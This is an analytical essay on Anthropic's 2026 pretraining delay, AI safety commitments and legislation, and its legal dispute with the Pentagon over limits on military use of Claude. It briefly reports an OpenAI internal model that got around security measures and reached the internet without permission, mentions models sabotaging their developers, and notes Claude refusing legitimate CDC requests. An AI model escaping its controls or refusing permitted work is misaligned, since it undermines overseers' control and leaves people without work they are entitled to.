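On 30 November 2026, nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic announced a delay that its policy did not require. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the company had postponed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Pretraining would start in January, at least six weeks late, so that Anthropic could improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Amodei was prepared to extend the delay. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that more than 100 technical employees moved to safety projects.

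*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both delayed training that autumn. OpenAI did so only after one of its internal models got around security measures and reached the internet without permission. Anthropic said no such incident had prompted its decision, which makes its delay better evidence of its intentions.

How much Anthropic gave up is less certain. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks its model slightly understates the effect. Other research continues during the delay, so Anthropic can make up most of the lost progress. If it can recover nearly all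 of it, it has probably sacrificed less of its lead than six weeks suggests, although it may still lose sales if its next product comes out late.

The delay was also meant to improve security. If the transferred staff make the model's weights much harder to steal, it will have been worthwhile even if it does not slow AI progress. Lifland prefers another measure in the same essay, a trial rule that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop the next. The group expects that following this rule throughout the period when AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks.

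Outsiders cannot easily check Anthropic's announced six-week pause in pretraining. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quoted the announcement on the forum LessWrong, where a reader wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks refining the results anyway. Another replied that an employee would expose such a trick. That is plausible, since Anthropic has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop its staff from raising safety concerns. But the public is then relying on employees to notice a breach, as it did with Google.

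Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the delay. One day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence, but it does not support the fear that investors will abandon a company as soon as it slows down.

### Does a lone promise only remove the careful company?

Anthropic's main argument for conditional promises is that AI risk depends on what every developer does. If one company stops while the others continue, the least careful developers will set the pace, and the company that stopped will no longer be able to do safety research on the best models or influence anyone else.

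Another reader of StanislavKrym's post put rough numbers on this. If things have an 80 percent chance of going well when a careful company leads and a 60 percent chance when a careless one does, a careful company that stops alone lowers the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points. But the calculation assumes that the careless companies would behave the same way without it. If they would slow down once their strongest competitor had gone, the chance without the careful company might be 75 percent, and stopping would lower the chance by only 5 points. If the chance without it were above 80 percent, stopping would be the better choice. Nobody knows these numbers, but Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field", so the effect is real.

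Careless competitors give a company a much better excuse for releasing a model early than for guarding it badly. A user whom one model refuses to help with a biological weapon can try a competitor's, so a single company's refusal may achieve little. But each company that protects its model's weights leaves thieves with one fewer model to steal, whatever its competitors do. Precautions against a model that sabotages the company running it also help regardless of what competitors do.

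So far the danger has been predicted but not observed. Anthropic wrote in its revised policy that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", and it had introduced its strictest safeguards to date on its own, at what it called reasonable cost. Google kept its weapons pledge for more than six years and remained one of the world's leading AI companies. A company that rules out only one kind of product may lose contracts, but it stays in the race. The argument is much stronger against a promise to stop training better models altogether, because everything else the company sells depends on them.

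Any company can use this reasoning, including one that never meant to be careful. Each can truthfully say that the others have made no firm promise, so none of them makes one. Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei was right about the dangers of a commercial race, but that Amodei's company was winning it. He asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all.

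Amodei's response to commercial competition is partly to have companies compete for recruits on responsible practices. The November essay describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had made them choose Anthropic. Amodei says those companies then become "much more interested" in it. Amodei is an executive praising Anthropic's own strategy, but the mechanism is believable, since employees had enough influence in 2018 to make Google give up a Pentagon contract.

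Rivalry between states gives companies no similar reason to be careful. One reason Amodei gives for Anthropic not stopping completely is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The AI Futures Project draws the opposite conclusion from the same rivalry. It wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious about a joint slowdown, and to resume only if negotiations fail. That signal would require a great sacrifice, but only a government could send it on behalf of the whole American industry.

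### Where a promise became law or contract

Some of these voluntary promises have since become legal duties. California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls for such frameworks. Anthropic counts these measures among the successes of its original policy.

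The Californian law makes it hard for a company to stop having a framework and risky to break one secretly, but it leaves most of the framework's content to the company. Particular promises are much easier to drop, because a developer may weaken its own rules if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and nothing in it prevented this.

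Amodei now proposes a federal law that would go further, requiring outside testing and letting the government block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Such a law would answer the companies' main objection, that they cannot act alone, because it would bind all American developers at once, though not Chinese ones. Lotz reports that on the same day OpenAI's leaders called for shared safety standards and limits on how capable AI may become. If the companies are sincere in their objection, they should support such a law. Their lobbying on the details of a bill would be better evidence of their sincerity than their essays are.

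A contract can also make a promise harder to drop, because it gives the other party the right to object. Google's pledge not to build weapons was only published on its website, so Google could delete it without asking anyone. A limit in a customer contract lasts until both sides agree to remove it or the contract ends. The Pentagon's demand that Anthropic give up such limits on military use led to their dispute in 2026.

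## Anthropic's limits on military use and the Pentagon

Anthropic sold its AI model Claude to the US armed forces on condition that they did not use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop both conditions. Anthropic refused, and he designated it a supply-chain risk to national security. According to CTV News, no American company had publicly received that label before.

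### What the limits covered

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The fullest public account of what followed is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Judge Rita Lin based it mostly on facts that neither side disputed.

The Pentagon's terms were looser than those for commercial customers. Its staff could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. The two prohibitions existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. The prohibitions apparently did not alarm the Pentagon at first, since after 18 months of vetting it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while they were in force.

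The disagreement began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. In January, Hegseth's AI strategy required such a clause in every contract for AI services.

### From ultimatum to lawsuit

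| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses" |
| 26 February | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refuses |
| 27 February | President Trump tells every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology; Hegseth tells military contractors to stop doing any business with the company |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk |
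| 5 March | The Pentagon's chief information officer tells its departments to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in San Francisco and Washington |
| 26 March | The San Francisco court suspends the measures challenged there |
| 8 April | The Washington court refuses to suspend a parallel designation under another law |
| 27 August | The San Francisco court rules for Anthropic |
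| 25 September | The Washington court rules for the Pentagon |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full Washington court to rehear the case |

Hegseth's threats at the February meeting are hard to reconcile. He said he might exclude Anthropic as a danger to military systems, or declare it essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without the limits. He also praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". Emil Michael, the under secretary, had written the case for the formal designation. On 4 March, a day after the designation, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a new contract.

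The formal designation was narrower than Hegseth's public order. Anthropic had replied to the order on 27 February that Hegseth had no legal power to stop military contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. When the official letter arrived, Amodei (2026) told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation affected only their use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

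### Why the courts disagreed

Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. Lin's case concerned the law that defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system. She found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. Claude does not change after installation, and Anthropic cannot alter it or switch it off. Government lawyers conceded that the technology was no riskier than other AI models but argued that the government could no longer trust the company. Michael's memo cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason. Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism.

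The Washington judges ruled 2–1 the other way. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought the designation was reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. The majority took seriously the danger that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly during a military operation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

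The majority's concern has some basis, since in 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. But a model's refusals come from its training and filters, so deleting two contract clauses would not prevent them. Lin noted that, by the government's own argument, accepting the Pentagon's terms could not have removed the danger.

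In early December 2026 the second designation is still in force, so the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its supply chain. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

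Even if Anthropic wins its lawsuits, the Pentagon will not have to accept the company's limits. Lin wrote that the department was free to choose another supplier. The lawsuits concern how severely the government may punish a company for refusing or criticising its terms.

### What rival suppliers signed

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. The wording it published allows use "for all lawful purposes", but bars OpenAI's system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon's policy, Directive 3000.09, allows a weapon to choose its own targets after senior officials have reviewed the weapon. OpenAI says the agreement refers to the rules as they stood when it signed, so later changes would not loosen it. Even if that is right, OpenAI has ruled out much less than Anthropic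 did.

The two companies' surveillance terms ended up closer together. OpenAI's first version relied mainly on existing law. After several days of criticism, the company announced an addition that barred intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial sellers. The Pentagon had therefore accepted from OpenAI a limit similar to one it had rejected from Anthropic. The word "intentional" leaves the Pentagon more room, but the concession suggests that the Pentagon had objected to more than the content of Anthropic's limit.

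OpenAI also argued that its arrangement offered better protection than Anthropic's because it would run the models in the cloud, keep its own safety filters and involve engineers with security clearances. This might let OpenAI notice misuse that Anthropic could not see. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the arrangements as "safety theater". Each company had an obvious interest in belittling the other's terms.

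Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly accepted an "all lawful use" standard for classified work a few days before Anthropic's deadline. Hegseth used the other suppliers as leverage, telling Anthropic that they had never raised such concerns. An "any lawful use" clause makes it risky for a supplier to be the only one with an ethical condition, since the Pentagon can buy from a competitor. Anthropic was in a stronger position than most suppliers. In March, Claude was the only AI system in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Decoder's *Anthropic officially deemed supply chain risk, CEO Amodei announces legal challenge*.

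### Who should decide what the military may do

The Pentagon argued that voters choose the president, that the president and Congress decide how the armed forces may fight, and that a supplier that adds its own prohibitions takes over part of that decision without having been elected. Michael also gave a practical example, saying that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. A commander under attack could not reasonably wait for the company to answer the phone.

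Thayer (2026) makes a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's policies. He accepts that a company "may criticize the government and decline its business", but objects to an essential supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. This objection is stronger when the Pentagon has no substitute for the product, but it mainly supports finding a second supplier, which the Pentagon was doing.

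Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said that the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement (WFMD). If so, Anthropic's limits would not have stopped the Pentagon from doing anything it wanted to do. The Pentagon's refusal to accept them is still understandable as a matter of principle, because the next supplier might forbid something it did want to do.

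Anthropic gave a different reason for each limit. It said that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. Amodei wrote in his statement of 26 February that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, and he offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not caught up with AI. American agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine these into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life.

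The reliability argument is partly technical, and the Pentagon could test it, as its own rules require. Anthropic knows its model's weaknesses better than most customers do, but it does not know the battlefield. The surveillance argument is harder to settle by testing, because a system that works perfectly could do the most harm. An "any lawful use" standard offers little protection against surveillance if the law permits too much. Still, in a democracy Congress should close that gap, and a limit in one company's contract is at best a temporary substitute.

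### China on both sides

Both sides said they wanted the United States to stay ahead of China. In his statement, Amodei noted that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by refusing to serve companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party, and had supported controls on chip exports. He saw the limits as part of what made an American lead worth having, and had argued in a January essay that democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

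In his January strategy, Hegseth treated the same race as a reason to move fast, since rivals would not wait. Michael told CBS News that the military had to prepare for what China was doing, and that it would not promise a company in writing to give up a way to defend the country.

Rivalry with China gave the Pentagon a serious argument against Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons and hardly any argument against its limit on domestic surveillance. If China deploys drones that choose their own targets and react faster than people can, an American force without such drones might lose a battle. But China's surveillance of its own citizens leaves American soldiers no worse off, so it gives the Pentagon no military reason to watch Americans.

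### What the refusal cost Anthropic

Anthropic had promised not to supply Claude for the two forbidden uses, and the Pentagon had promised in the contract not to use it that way. Journalists, employees and competitors would probably have noticed if Anthropic had dropped this condition, but only people with access to the Pentagon's systems would have known if the Pentagon had broken its promise.

Anthropic risked a great deal. When Amodei refused, he knew that Hegseth had threatened to bar the company from working with the Pentagon, its partners and other federal agencies. Anthropic later told the court that the full measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related customers by 50 to 100 percent, and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars. These are Anthropic's own estimates, and it had reason to make them large because it was suing, but the government did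 not rebut them. Most of the projected loss depended on Hegseth's wider order to contractors, which Lin suspended within a month.

Critics can point to what Anthropic gained. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store the weekend after the ban. Michael had already accused the company in a memo of using the negotiations for "public relations", and government lawyers later told Lin that Anthropic's valuation had risen. She answered that the increase reflected her order suspending the measures.

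The possible gains make the refusal a weaker signal of commitment, but it is still some evidence. Nobody could have counted on those gains on 26 February, and a company that cared only about money would probably have signed, as Anthropic's competitors did. Breaking the promise would have hurt Anthropic too, because it would have angered staff, many of whom joined because of the company's reputation for caution, and Amodei had just defended such limits in public.

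The limits were also narrow. They ruled out mass surveillance of Americans but not of anyone else. They allowed Claude to help choose targets as long as the weapon was not fully autonomous, and Amodei said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation. Anthropic also said that Claude was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, which made refusing that use easier than refusing one it thought Claude could handle.

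Anthropic kept its military limits when doing so became very inconvenient and put one group of customers at risk, the hardest test of those limits so far. Its conduct on another promise suggests how far its commitment goes. In the same month, it dropped its unconditional promise to pause the development of dangerous models, which could have halted its main business, and made any pause depend on what competitors did. The military limits will face a harder test if Claude becomes reliable enough for autonomous weapons and China is already using them.

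### What other companies could learn

Anthropic's experience in 2026 suggests that a supplier that refuses the Pentagon's terms could lose customers who have nothing to do with the contract, as well as the contract itself. More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic about the consequences of working with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for work at the Food and Drug Administration. After the September ruling, *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, written by Blank Rome lawyers for Law360, suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

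The courts have not yet settled how large this risk is. In April the Washington judges refused to suspend the designation after weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with how the military obtains AI during a conflict (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In its petition for a rehearing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the final ruling gives the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. If the full court agrees with Anthropic, a company that sets an ethical limit may again stand to lose only the value of the contract.

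Anthropic was also in a better position to refuse than most companies. It had many other customers and a model that the government still wanted. In April, while the lawsuits continued, White House officials discussed working with the company on its new model, Mythos. A small company that sells mostly to the armed forces would have had neither advantage, and may decide to promise no limits at all, or to negotiate them quietly and give way when the Pentagon objects. Some employees of OpenAI and Google seem to have drawn a different lesson, as they filed a brief in support of Anthropic, their employers' competitor.

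### What foreign governments could infer

The dispute does not show that the United States has broken any promise about military AI. The Political Declaration lets each state choose its own safeguards and does not require it to accept a supplier's. The Pentagon could reject Anthropic's conditions and still test its weapons carefully.

But a foreign government could reasonably trust American assurances less. The Pentagon said it did not want to do either of the things Anthropic prohibited, yet it refused to be bound to that by contract with Anthropic. Its later concession to OpenAI on surveillance is better evidence of restraint than Parnell's statement, because it is at least a written obligation. On weapons, it agreed to little beyond its existing policy, Directive 3000.09. A diplomat who wants to know whether American commanders will keep people in control should therefore watch that directive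 more closely than spokesmen's statements.

Allies may care more about how the Pentagon treated a warning about reliability. The Declaration commits governments to testing each system rigorously and defining its uses clearly. Anthropic said its own product was unsafe for a particular use, and officials responded by threatening the company. They may have had good reasons to doubt its motives. But an ally that plans to connect its forces to American systems needs suppliers to report such weaknesses early, and the threat gives other suppliers a reason not to.

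Allied governments also have a narrower reason for concern. Neither Anthropic's limit on surveillance nor OpenAI's protects their citizens.
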